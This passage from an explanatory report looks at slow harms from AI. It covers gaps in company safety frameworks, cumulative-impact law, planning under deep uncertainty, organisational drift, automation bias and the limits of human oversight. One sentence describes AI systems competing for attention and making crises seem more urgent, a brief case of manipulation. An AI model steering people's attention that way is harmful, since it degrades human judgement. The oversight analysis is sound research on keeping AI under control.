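OpenAI's framework is the most explicit about why it leaves risks out. OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what was possible before, and "instantaneous or irremediable". "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, which is hundreds of times the $1 billion threshold in the state laws.

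Unlike those laws, OpenAI's definition of severity doesn't require a single incident. A slow loss of skills across many professions could, in principle, cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and it could qualify if it were irreversible. But a slow harm that people could still reverse wouldn't qualify, even though acting at that stage would do the most good. OpenAI could avoid this problem by tracking harms that are likely to become irreversible, though it would need to predict that from early and rather weak evidence.

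A company may still work on a risk that its framework leaves out. Anthropic staff, for example, helped write the study of 1.5 million Claude conversations that looked for distorted beliefs and judgements. But that study was voluntary, and the company could choose not to repeat it. A framework with published limits at least lets outsiders notice when a company stops tracking a risk.

### Orphan risks

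*Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* (2026), a preprint by Andrew Maynard on his site Future of Being Human, tries to explain which risks company policies leave out. Maynard compared safety and compliance documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published between 2023 and 2026. He argues that a risk is more likely to stay in a company's own framework if it is measurable, severe and easy to audit, and if dealing with it doesn't put the company at a competitive disadvantage. He calls important risks that don't pass these filters "orphans".

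His main example is persuasion. OpenAI's first framework, in December 2023, treated it as seriously as cyberattacks, with its own scale from low to critical. The company removed it in April 2025 because it didn't fit a framework for severe harms, and said it would handle persuasion through usage policies and investigations of misuse instead. In May 2026 OpenAI included "harmful manipulation" in a new document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, and described its approach to this risk as exploratory.

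Maynard sees little evidence that manipulation had suddenly become more likely in the meantime. He concludes that regulators had begun to influence the list, and he uses the term "safety differential" for the gap between the risks a company selects and those regulators select for it.

The dates fit his account, but the legal texts suggest that the EU Code is a much more likely reason for its return than California's law. The Code lists harmful manipulation as one of its four risks, while California's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't mention persuasion or manipulation.

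Google DeepMind is a partial exception to the pattern, because it added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. This doesn't contradict Maynard, who claims only that most self-chosen frameworks omit the risk. DeepMind also made the addition two months after the Code was published, so we can't be sure it was independent of regulation.

The documents support some of the four filters better than others. OpenAI lists measurability and severity among its criteria. The competitive cost filter remains an inference, because a company is unlikely to write down that it dropped a risk because addressing it would lose it too many customers. Maynard developed the paper from a draft he had produced with Fable 5, a model made by Anthropic, one of the companies he examines. That connection is less of a concern because anyone can check the dates and wording of public documents.

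The larger problem for slow harms is that regulators choose which risks to cover in much the same way as companies do. The state laws set a minimum number of victims and require an identifiable incident, and the EU Code names four risks that are fairly easy to describe. Neither these rules nor the companies' own lists include loss of skills or emotional dependence. Maynard's safety differential for these harms is therefore close to zero, but only because neither regulators nor companies cover them. The measure can detect a risk that regulators have noticed and companies have dropped, but not one that both have overlooked.

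### Cumulative effects in environmental law

Environmental law has dealt with this problem for much longer. The US National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect in 1970, makes federal agencies study the environmental effects of major projects before approving or funding them. In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House body, issued rules requiring agencies to consider cumulative impacts, including the effects of "individually minor but collectively significant actions taking place over a period of time", no matter who took those actions.

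Suppose ten data centres each take 3% of a river's summer flow. Separate reviews might find each one's effect acceptable. Under the 1978 rules, an agency reviewing the tenth would have had to consider all ten together, and so a loss of 30% of the flow.

The Trump administration removed the definition of cumulative impacts in 2020, and the Biden administration restored it in 2022. In February 2025, after Donald Trump returned to office, the council announced it was withdrawing all its rules under the Act, effective in April. Agencies must still study a project's reasonably foreseeable effects, and some cumulative effects are foreseeable. But each agency now follows its own procedures, and no binding government-wide rule requires it to add up the effects of separate projects.

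A Supreme Court decision in May 2025, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, gave agencies more freedom to leave effects out of their reviews. The court held that the agency reviewing a proposed crude-oil railway in Utah didn't have to study the effects of separate projects, such as new oil drilling at one end or refining at the other. An agency that approves a power line across federal land might likewise decide not to study the data centre that will use the electricity. In July 2025, Trump ordered agencies to look for ways to exempt data-centre projects from detailed review.

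There were reasons to want faster reviews. The council found in 2020 that full environmental impact statements had taken four and a half years on average. A review that long can delay a transmission line for wind power as well as one for a data centre. But it isn't clear how much time agencies would save by leaving out only cumulative effects.

The withdrawal also affects fewer data centres than it might seem. A company that builds on private land with private money often needs no major federal approval, so the Act may never apply. Even where it does, agencies only have to study the damage, not prevent it. They normally study it once, before construction, so they might never check whether the river recovered as they had predicted.

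State laws therefore matter more for many projects. California's environmental review law still requires public agencies to assess cumulative impacts before they approve a project. Texas has no general law of this kind.

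## How can anyone plan decades ahead when forecasts disagree?

An agency that reviews the cumulative effects of a data centre has to guess what other people will build along the same river over the next few decades. Anyone planning for slow harms from AI has to guess in a similar way how AI itself will develop, and forecasters disagree widely about that.

Forecasts differ by decades on when AI will match people at most mental work, usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI). Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports that some experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that the *State of AI Report 2026*, by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicts AGI in 2027 but doesn't define it. Lee contrasts the report with LEAP, a panel whose experts gave a median date of 2050, assuming AGI arrives this century. The panel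 took AGI to mean AI that outperforms top professionals at non-physical work for at most five times the cost. Forecasters also change their minds. In February 2026 the team behind the scenario *AI 2027* judged that progress had run at about two-thirds of the pace they expected, and moved their date for AGI to between 2029 and 2032, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). Most people, by contrast, had expected too little progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that almost everyone except the leaders of AI companies had underestimated it.

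Even a planner who knew the correct date for AGI would know fairly little about slow harms. For example, whether doctors lose their skills for good depends partly on how quickly they can relearn them, which nobody has measured well. This is deep uncertainty, where people do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model or the probabilities. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes how people who plan around a single forecast may argue about it and do nothing, or trust it and have no plan for when it fails.

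### Testing a plan against many futures

Robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and others at RAND helped develop, starts from a plan instead of a forecast. Analysts look for futures in which the plan would fail, then try to improve the plan. *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (Lempert, 2019) presents the method as a way to use computers to make better decisions without better predictions.

The people involved first agree on what they want to achieve, what they could do, what they don't know, and which models could connect their actions to the results. They needn't agree on how likely anything is. Analysts then run the models under many different assumptions, thousands to millions of times according to Lempert's slides on the method, and look for conditions that the failed runs share. Finally, everyone compares the costs of the plans that fail least often, changes the plans if necessary,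 and repeats the test.

We can do a small version by hand, with invented numbers. A hospital network wants to keep the strain from AI below 80 units, the limit in the first worked example. It doesn't know whether 5, 10 or 15 units will arrive each year, or whether 5%, 10%, 15% or 20% of the strain will heal each year, so there are 12 possible futures. Strain eventually settles at the yearly inflow divided by the healing rate, so we can check every plan in every future.

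| Plan | Futures in which strain passes 80 | Conditions in which the plan fails |
|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 6 of 12 | All futures with 5% healing, and some with 10% or 15% |
| Halve the inflow | 2 of 12 | 5% healing, with an original inflow of 10 or 15 |
| Raise healing by 5 percentage points | 3 of 12 | 5% healing with an inflow of 10 or 15, or 10% healing with an inflow of 15 |
| Do both | 0 of 12 | None |

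Halving the inflow fails only where healing is very slow. So the network could start with that measure, spend its research budget on estimating the healing rate, and add the second measure if the rate turns out to be near 5%. It would know what to monitor without first having to decide which future is likely.

Lempert's slides describe a case from Sacramento, California, where regional planners wanted to improve mobility and equity while meeting strict limits on greenhouse gases. Analysts used algorithms to find the conditions under which the region's 2016 transport plan was vulnerable.

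Two failures in the table's 12 futures don't mean a 17% chance of failure, because those two futures might be much more or less likely than the others. The counts also depend on which futures are tested. If only 2% of the strain healed on its own and 15 units arrived each year, strain would settle at about 107 even with both measures. So people who refuse to give probabilities still have to decide which futures are plausible enough to test, which is partly a judgement about probability.

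### The plan with the smallest regret

A plan that never fails may cost too much. Planners can compare plans by calculating regret, the difference between a plan's loss in a given future and the loss of the best plan for that future. The numbers in this illustration are also invented. Losses include the cost of the plan and any harm it fails to prevent, and regrets are in brackets.

| Plan | No build-up | Slow build-up | Fast build-up | Largest regret |
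|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | 30 (30) | 30 (10) | 30 (0) | 30 |
| Act in stages | 10 (10) | 20 (0) | 45 (15) | 15 |
| Wait | 0 (0) | 40 (20) | 100 (70) | 70 |

If harm builds up fast, acting now is the best plan, with a loss of 30. Acting in stages loses 45, for a regret of 15, and waiting loses 100, for a regret of 70. A planner who wants to minimize the largest possible regret would act in stages.

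But suppose there is a 90% chance of no build-up, a 5% chance of a slow one and a 5% chance of a fast one. The expected loss is then 30 for acting now, 12.25 for acting in stages and 7 for waiting. Waiting does best because it causes no loss if there is no build-up, which is the most likely outcome. Someone who trusts these probabilities and cares only about the average result should wait.

The best plan depends on how far we trust the 90%. If the two kinds of build-up are equally likely, acting in stages has the lowest expected loss when the chance of no build-up is between about 11% and 79%. Above that range, waiting is better, and below it, acting now is better. So two people who put the chance of no build-up at 25% and 75% could disagree widely about AI and still choose the same plan. That is a better argument for staging than the regret rule alone.

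Oddly, adding a plan that the rule rejects can also change which of the other plans it selects. For example, a fourth plan might lose 50 with no build-up or a slow one, but only 5 with a fast one. Its largest regret is 50, so the rule rejects it. But adding it lowers the best possible loss in a fast build-up from 30 to 5, which raises the regret of staging to 40. The rule then selects acting now instead of staging, although neither plan's losses have changed.

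### Planning a sequence of actions

Planners who act in stages need to know when to start the next one. In 2013, Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues set out a method for this called dynamic adaptive policy pathways.

Planners first work out the conditions in which the present policy would stop meeting its goal. Haasnoot and colleagues call this an adaptation tipping point, although it needn't involve the self-reinforcing feedback of a true tipping point. Planners then list the actions that could take over and the conditions in which each of those would fail. They draw the options like a metro map, where each action is a line and stations are places to switch lines. Some switches are impossible because one action can rule out another. Planners choose a first action and decide which later ones to keep available. They also pick signposts, which are the indicators they will watch, and triggers,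 which are the values at which the next action begins.

Suppose a health service wants 90% of its radiologists to pass a test of reading scans without AI. Its planners think monthly practice will be enough until AI reads 60% of scans. After that, they would reserve some scans for doctors to read without AI, and once AI reads 85%, they would train a small group of specialists who never use it. Forecasters may disagree about whether AI will read 60% of scans in 2029 or 2045, but this changes only the dates of the actions, not their order. The last action also needs people who can still teach the skill, so it will no longer be possible if the service waits until they have all retired.

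### The Thames Estuary plan

London has used a plan of this kind since 2012. The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, leads Thames Estuary 2100, a programme to protect the area from tidal flooding until the end of the century. The best-known defence is the Thames Barrier, a row of steel gates that the agency closes when a high tide or storm threatens to flood the city. As the sea rises, the agency has to close the gates more often, which leaves less time for maintenance. Brand and Haigh put the limit for reliable operation at an average of 50 closures a year.

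The number of closures is a useful signpost, but the agency couldn't wait for the fiftieth closure before planning a replacement. The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* says the agency must choose among seven options by 2040 so that the chosen one is working by 2070. The options include upgrading the present barrier and building a new one downstream. Until it chooses, the agency needs rights to the land for all seven. If sea-level projections change, the deadlines may move, but the required wall heights will stay the same. As in the radiology example, the plan separates what people need to build from when they need it.

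Environment Agency staff check indicators such as the number of homes and the condition of defences every five years, and update the whole plan every ten, according to the agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*. The first full update, published in 2023, moved the deadline for raising defences upstream of the barrier from 2065 to 2050, and the deadline for choosing the barrier's future from 2050 to 2040, according to *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*. The agency also increased the time for planning upgrades downstream from 5 years to between 10 and 15. The planners therefore had to correct their estimate of how long people take to act, as well as their estimates of how the sea would change.

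The update also supports keeping options open. In 2012 the agency favoured two options for the barrier. It later found that the costs and benefits of all the options were much closer than it had thought, and four of them now look about equally good. If it had committed in 2012, it might have ruled out similarly good options for no gain.

The dates may soon change again. In August 2026 Greenwich Wire (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reported that officials had told ministers the barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060, because the agency was closing it more often than expected. The IET, an engineering institution, cited the same story and put the cost at at least £20 billion. The current schedule allows 30 years between the choice and a working defence. With the same lead time, a replacement between 2050 and 2060 would require a decision between 2020 and 2030, and part of that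 period has already passed. The agency might build faster, but the monitoring hasn't removed the problem of delay.

Setting a trigger for an action doesn't secure the money for it either. The IET put the updated plan's estimated cost at £16 billion and reported a funding gap. The Environment Agency also owns only 12% of the estuary's flood defences, so it depends on other owners to do much of the work.

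Sea level is an unusually good signpost, since people agree how to measure it and its physics is well understood. Human influence over institutions has no comparable measure. The Thames plan is evidence that an organisation can keep reviewing its decisions for over a decade, but it is weaker evidence that the method would work as well for AI.

### How early does the trigger have to be?

If pressure grows by a steady percentage each year, we can calculate the latest safe trigger:

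trigger = threshold ÷ (1 + growth rate)^(lead time in years)

If pressure grows by 20% a year and a remedy takes seven years, the trigger for starting the remedy is 28% of the threshold (1 ÷ 1.2^7). Nearly three-quarters of the rise is still to come at that point, so the people who would pay for the remedy may see little reason to start.

The lead time has to include any delay in noticing that the pressure has passed the trigger. Officials who check only every five years, as in the Thames plan, may find out almost five years late, so to be safe they should add five years to the seven. The table gives the latest safe trigger for several combinations, as a percentage of the threshold.

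| Growth each year | 2-year lead time | 7-year lead time | 12-year lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 83% | 51% | 32% |
| 20% | 69% | 28% | 11% |
| 30% | 59% | 16% | 4% |

Errors in the growth rate matter too. A planner who expects 20% growth and sets the trigger at 28% of the threshold will act about two years too late if growth is really 30%, because the pressure will reach the threshold in under five years instead of seven. The calculation also assumes that we know where the threshold is. For AI we usually don't, and early warning signals are too unreliable for us to locate it from them alone.

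### What is a distant harm worth today?

Governments often compare the cost of acting now with the benefit of preventing later harm, and they usually give later harm less weight, a practice called discounting. To find today's value of a harm, we divide it by (1 + discount rate)^(years until it happens). A harm of $1 billion in 50 years is worth about $475 million today at a rate of 1.5%, $228 million at 3%, and $34 million at 7%. A programme that costs $100 million today and certainly prevents the harm is therefore worth the money at 1.5% or 3%, but not at 7%.

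Regret tables also depend on the discount rate. *Lecture 04* (2025), a set of teaching notes, defines regret using present values, following work by Lempert and Collins. Suppose the loss of 100 from waiting in a fast build-up is undiscounted and falls 30 years from now. At 3%, its present value is 41, still more than the cost of acting now. At 7%, it is 13, so waiting looks better than acting now even in the future where harm builds up fastest.

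One reason people discount the future is that future people will probably be richer, so an extra dollar will matter less to them than to someone today. This reasoning is fairly uncontroversial if they will be richer, but a harm that slowly damages the economy could make them poorer, and then the same reasoning would give their losses more weight.

The ethical dispute is mostly about the other reason, pure time preference, which is giving people's well-being less weight simply because it comes later. The mathematician and economist Frank Ramsey considered this indefensible in 1928. A person who loses her livelihood in 2076 suffers as much as someone who loses it today, and she has no vote on the policy. In his 2006 review of climate economics for the British government, Nicholas Stern set this part of the discount rate at only 0.1% a year, to allow for the chance that humanity will not survive.

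William Nordhaus, another climate economist, objected that discount rates should match the returns people actually earn and the choices they make. If an investment earns 7%, $34 million invested today will grow to $1 billion in 50 years, enough to compensate the victims. Spending $100 million to prevent the harm would leave everyone with less. This is a good argument when money can repair the damage and someone sets it aside. It is much weaker for a permanent loss of influence over government, because people may have no way to buy it back.

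Permanent harms also make the choice of discount rate more important. If a harm costs $1 billion every year from year 50 onwards, its value today is about $32 billion at 1.5% but only $0.5 billion at 7%. That is a difference of about 60 times, compared with 14 times for a single loss in year 50. Calculation can't settle the ethical question of which rate to use, but a planner can run the analysis at several rates and report whether the choice of plan changes.

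### Has AI policy adopted these methods?

*Adaptive management*, in which regulators monitor results and revise their rules, is common in environmental policy, and *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) proposes it for AI. The paper observes that existing frameworks already provide for change. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, for example, calls its AI risk framework a "living document", though that phrase doesn't specify what evidence would trigger a revision.

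*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) argues that governments' rules for AI should work in several plausible futures up to 2030. That is a sensible test for a procurement rule, but a profession could do well in all of those futures and still run short of experts in 2045.

Mengesha applies robust decision making to AI companies more directly. He says their safety policies have clear triggers for dangerous capabilities but none for some other harms, such as psychological harm that emerges in vulnerable people after sustained use. He proposes a public registry of scenarios. AI developers, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do, and what resources they had set aside. The authority running the registry would look for gaps and incompatible plans.

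One scenario for a slow harm might be a 10% fall in doctors' unaided test scores across a third of hospitals. The developer might plan to wait for the medical regulator, while the regulator plans to wait for the hospitals. A registry of such plans could reveal this deadlock years before the scores fell. But the registry is only a proposal, and a company can file an impressive plan that it doesn't intend to follow. Mengesha suggests that companies could put up a bond and lose it if they failed to act on their own triggers.

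### Is AI too fast for this?

Methods designed for flood defences may seem too slow for a technology that changes within months. If a pressure doubled every six months and the remedy took seven years, the trigger would have to be set at 0.006% of the threshold, a level far too low to detect, so nobody could use it.

However, a one-year lead time would raise the trigger to 25%. When pressure grows quickly, preparing the response in advance therefore helps much more than improving the forecast. Some responses can be quick, as when the governor of Texas paused data-centre connections within a day. Where a quick response isn't possible, the only protection is to act before there is a clear sign of trouble, and planners have to accept that they will sometimes act unnecessarily.

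Some harms build up slowly even when new models arrive quickly. Power plants still last for decades, and training for a profession still takes years. The *Observer* article argues that even if AI progress stopped today, the effects of existing systems would take more than a decade to work through institutions and labour markets. That is an informal judgement, but it illustrates that the pace of new models and the pace at which harms build up are separate things to measure.

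### Will people honour the triggers?

A trigger that people agreed to in 2026 may look very expensive to act on when it is reached in 2036. Mengesha argues that companies have reasons to resist fixed triggers from the start, because vague commitments leave managers more freedom and preserve their bargaining power with regulators. Each false alarm makes a trigger less credible and adds to the pressure to relax it, while a trigger set too high lets harm build up unnoticed. He also notes that Anthropic would allow itself to lower its safeguards if another developer passed the same capability threshold without them. This condition is at least public, but it means that one careless company could weaken the commitments of the others.

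Planners can have good reasons to change a trigger. The Environment Agency moved its deadlines because it had learned more about the sea and about its own planning. The expense of building walls would have been a worse reason. A good agreement could state in advance who may change a trigger and what evidence they need, so that outsiders can judge whether a change is justified.

Setting a precise limit may also help. Mengesha cites experiments in which groups had to contribute enough money to avoid a simulated climate catastrophe. Cooperation collapsed when players weren't sure where the threshold was, even among those who understood the stakes. A clear limit might therefore be easier to defend than a vague one, even if officials had to choose the exact number somewhat arbitrarily.

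### Could early action make things worse?

Suppose that in 2027 a government requires a doctor to check every scan that AI reads. Hospitals hire staff, software companies build products around the rule, and medical schools redesign their courses. Ten years later, it turns out that doctors keep their skills better if they read a tenth of the scans without AI. By then, the government's attempt to prevent one lock-in has created another, because many people have jobs and contracts that depend on the old rule and will probably oppose changing it.

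Disagreement among forecasts is a good reason to begin with actions that are useful in many futures and easy to undo, such as measuring skills before AI arrives. It doesn't justify doing nothing, because waiting can also remove options. For example, if the Environment Agency didn't secure land for a new flood barrier, developers might build on it. But while the land is reserved, nobody can use it for much else.

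*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) recommends treating AI rules as provisional and giving institutions the authority to revise them. That would make mistakes easier to correct, but also make good rules easier to weaken. For example, a law that expires after five years unless legislators renew it limits the damage from a bad idea, but its opponents can end it just by blocking the renewal vote.

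## Why do people and organisations let small problems pile up?

A trigger only works if someone notices that it has been reached and is willing to act. Safety researchers have studied why people so often fail to notice or act for about fifty years, mostly by looking at industrial and transport accidents. Their general term for the problem is drift, the slow movement of an organisation's normal practice away from its safety margins, but they disagree about what causes it.

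### Four accounts of how disasters build up

The British sociologist Barry Turner read official inquiries into accidents for *Man-Made Disasters* (1978). He found that most of the disasters had an incubation period, often several years long, when events that contradicted people's beliefs about danger piled up without anyone connecting them. In 1966 a heap of waste from a coal mine slid onto a school in Aberfan, Wales, and killed 144 people, 116 of them children. Residents had complained about the heap, and other heaps nearby had slid before. But the coal industry associated danger with work underground and had no policy for waste heaps.

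In Turner's account, people miss the warnings or dismiss them. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the American sociologist Diane Vaughan described how people may instead notice a warning, investigate it properly and decide that the risk is acceptable. They then come to see the problem as normal and judge the next one against that new standard. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

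Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, put more weight on everyday pressures. In a 1997 paper he pictured work inside three boundaries. The organisation goes bankrupt if work crosses the first, staff have more work than they can manage if it crosses the second, and accidents happen if it crosses the third. Managers push work away from the first boundary and staff push it away from the second, so together they push it towards accidents. People hear about cost and workload every day, but they may get no signal that they are close to an accident. If a system has several layers of protection, one can fail without any visible effect because the others still work.

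Sidney Dekker's *Drift into Failure* (2011) looks beyond the organisation to its regulators, suppliers and competitors. One of his cases is Alaska Airlines Flight 261, which crashed in January 2000 and killed all 88 people on board after a poorly greased screw in the tail wore out. In the mid-1980s the airline greased the part about every 700 flight hours. By 1996 it had extended the interval, in several steps, to about 2,550 hours. It followed the accepted procedures each time, so the system meant to protect passengers helped to approve the longer intervals.

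Suppose a hospital's AI has missed a certain kind of fracture for a year. An investigator following Turner would look for a complaint that never reached anyone who could act on it. One following Vaughan would read the minutes of meetings where staff discussed earlier misses and accepted them. One following Rasmussen would compare the number of scans per doctor with the time a proper check takes, and one following Dekker would ask why the regulator had approved each reduction in checking. It matters which of them is right, because a better complaints system won't help if staff heard the complaints and considered the risk acceptable.

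### The Challenger decisions

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in a booster rocket. Two rubber rings sealed each joint, the second as a backup.

The design allowed for no damage to the rings. But in November 1981, on the shuttle's second flight, gas eroded about 0.05 inches of one ring. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, tested rings with deeper cuts and found that a ring missing 0.095 inches still held at about three times the pressure of a real launch. The joint also had a second ring, so it seemed reasonable to fly again.

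At the end of 1982 NASA stopped counting the second ring as a reliable backup, because the joint could open too far under pressure for it to seal. But engineers still expected it to work in the first moments after ignition, when the first ring was most likely to fail, and NASA kept flying under a formal waiver. When more rings came back damaged in 1984, the engineers calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.09 inches, just inside the limit they had tested. The original standard had allowed no damage, but they were now checking whether damage stayed within a limit.

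In January 1985, after the coldest launch so far, gas got past the first ring in two joints. Thiokol's engineers suspected the cold, which stiffens rubber, but the second rings had held and the engineers did not expect such weather again soon. On a flight that April, gas burned through a first ring in another kind of joint and damaged the second. Thiokol concluded that a leak test had missed a badly seated ring, and made the test stricter. NASA imposed a formal constraint on launches, then waived it for each flight. The engineer Roger Boisjoly warned his managers that a failure could kill people, and Thiokol set up a team to work on the seals.

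On the evening before Challenger's last flight, engineers at Thiokol expected the joints to be at about 29°F (−2°C) at launch. They recommended waiting for at least 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature in their experience. NASA managers objected that gas had also got past an O-ring at 75°F (24°C), so the data didn't show that cold was to blame. The engineers couldn't prove that it was. After a private discussion, Thiokol's managers overruled them and recommended launching.

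The data could have settled the argument. A presidential commission later found ring damage on all four flights with joints at 63°F or below, but on only three of about twenty warmer flights. The people on the call had looked mainly at the flights with damage, and the pattern is hard to see without the flights that had none.

Vaughan argues that managers mostly followed the rules, and that the rules and the engineering culture led them to the wrong answer. She rejects the popular explanation that they knowingly broke the rules to keep to a schedule. Her argument is convincing for the years before 1986. It is harder to accept for the evening before the launch, when the engineers who knew the joint best had to prove that launching was dangerous instead of showing, as usual, that it was safe.

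### Is drift visible only afterwards?

A story like this is easy to tell once we know how it ended. In experiments in the 1970s, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found that people who knew the outcome of an event thought it had been more predictable than people who didn't know the outcome did. The shuttle had hundreds of parts whose failure could destroy it, and NASA accepted odd results from many of them without a disaster.

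Accident inquiries also look only at organisations that had accidents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 300 of 1,000 factories tolerate small departures from their safety rules. Ten factories have a serious accident, and nine of those are among the 300. Inquiries would find this drift behind 90% of the accidents. But 291 of the 300 had no serious accident, so anyone who had predicted one at all 300 would have been wrong 97% of the time.

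Drift does raise the chance of an accident in this example, from about 0.14% to 3%. But investigators who studied only the ten accidents couldn't distinguish this from a world where 90% of all factories drift and drift has no effect on accidents. To tell the two apart, they would have to measure drift in many organisations before anything went wrong.

The loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 was a kind of test of Vaughan's account, which she had already published. Columbia broke up on its return to Earth because insulating foam had damaged its wing during launch. Foam had come off on many earlier flights, and NASA had come to treat it mainly as a maintenance problem. The accident board noted the parallel with Challenger. A second case from the same agency is weak evidence about organisations in general, but it suggests that knowing about drift isn't enough to stop it.

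### Automation bias

Many plans for AI rely on a person to catch its mistakes. That person may show automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the strength of this bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

The preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

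Doctors given unaltered AI advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given some flawed advice. The first group's first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, and the second group's in 76.1%. So even trained doctors who are free to ignore an AI do worse when its advice is wrong. But every doctor in the trial had access to AI, so we can't tell how they would have done without it. The doctors given flawed advice also missed out on three pieces of good advice, which may explain part of the gap instead of misplaced trust.

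*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that gives stronger evidence of misplaced trust. They showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, to build confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% and 19.8% correctly, and they would probably have done better than 19.8% with no suggestion at all.

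Other evidence is more reassuring. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. The four that didn't all tested experts on tasks that fitted their jobs, while five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the answer. Doctors may well be more careful with a real patient than with a written case, but they may be less careful with the sixtieth scan of a shift than with the sixth case in a trial.

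Reliance on a tool can also decline over time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2018 study by Stevenson, in which judges in Kentucky at first adjusted to a risk-scoring tool's recommendations, then drifted back to their earlier habits.

### Authority without the means to use it

People who design oversight usually distinguish three roles. A person "in the loop" approves each decision, one "on the loop" monitors the system and steps in for exceptions, and one "over the loop" sets goals and reviews overall performance. These terms describe what people are allowed to do, but whether they can do it depends on their time, skill and information.

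Suppose an official has to approve 200 AI decisions on benefit claims in an eight-hour day. If a proper check takes ten minutes, she can check only 48 of them. If four of the 200 decisions are wrong and she picks her 48 at random, she will check about one of the four. She will approve the other three unchecked, and the records will list every case as reviewed by a human. If Rasmussen's model is right, her workload will probably rise, because most checks find nothing and look like wasted effort.

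More time won't help a reviewer catch errors that she can't recognise. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that supposedly came from an AI. Everyone could reject any figure, and the rules for judging them were on the screen. Participants caught 82% of simple slips such as swapped digits, but only 31% of errors they had to understand the rules to spot. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth made no meaningful difference.

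Some participants also had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected one. They rejected fewer figures, which fits the idea that people avoid extra work. But they also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. Anyone judging oversight by how often people overruled the AI would have thought it had got worse, when it was about as good as before.

Skill can also shrink with disuse, as may have happened to the Polish doctors who detected fewer adenomas after they began using AI. An overseer who sees only the AI's summary may lack the information to question it, even if she has the skill and time. The Thiokol engineers knew the joint well and had the authority to object, but they lacked the power to make their managers act on the objection.

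### A model of institutions that cannot recover

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes how a whole government could keep its authority but lose the capacity to use it. Policy myopia is the habit of putting visible crises ahead of less visible risks that may matter more. In Sahoo's account, AI systems that compete for attention make crises seem more urgent, so governments move money and analysts from prevention to emergencies. Experts on long-term risks leave because the emergencies keep interrupting their work. Officials then delegate more decisions to AI and get less practice at making their own. Eventually, rebuilding the lost expertise would cost more than any institution is willing to pay.

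In his simulations, governments reach this point after 15 to 20 years without mitigation. Standard measures, such as formal channels for challenging an AI's decisions, delay it to between 25 and 35 years. A chart in the same paper gives 18 years without mitigation and 25 with it, which is a much shorter delay. The central equation is simple:

capacity next year = capacity this year × (1 − 8% × share of decisions delegated − 9% if capacity goes unused)

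Capacity can't rise in this equation. It stays level only if officials delegate nothing and keep using their skills; otherwise it falls. So the finding that ordinary measures delay the loss but don't prevent it follows largely from how Sahoo wrote the equation.

The dates depend on the rates of loss and on where the threshold, or point of no return, lies. If officials delegated everything and stopped using their own capacity at once, that capacity would fall by 17% a year. Half would be gone in under four years, nine-tenths in about 12 and 95% in about 16. Sahoo gives no value for the threshold, so we can't tell which of these he means. With lower rates of loss he gets 40 to 50 years, and with higher ones 8 to 12. He is reassured to find a threshold in every case, but his equation only allows capacity to decline, so if it keeps declining at a steady rate it will eventually cross any threshold.

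Rebuilding could change the answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government starts with 100 units of capacity, loses 17% a year and trains enough people to add 5 units a year. Capacity settles at about 29, so it never falls to a threshold of 10. If the government added only 1 unit a year, capacity would fall towards 6 and cross the threshold. Sahoo argues that institutions wouldn't find it worthwhile to rebuild. He may be right, but this is an assumption, and it needs evidence more than any other part of the model.

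His limited evidence comes from the US federal budget. By his count, spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024 and did not recover when the economy did. These figures depend on which programmes he counted as prevention, and he acknowledges that one country isn't enough. He also describes the 2007 amount as about 86% of total federal spending, which can't be right, since the government spent more than $2.7 trillion that year. His proposed indicators seem more useful than his dates. For example, researchers could check whether experts leave prevention jobs faster than emergency ones.

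### Two delays in 2026

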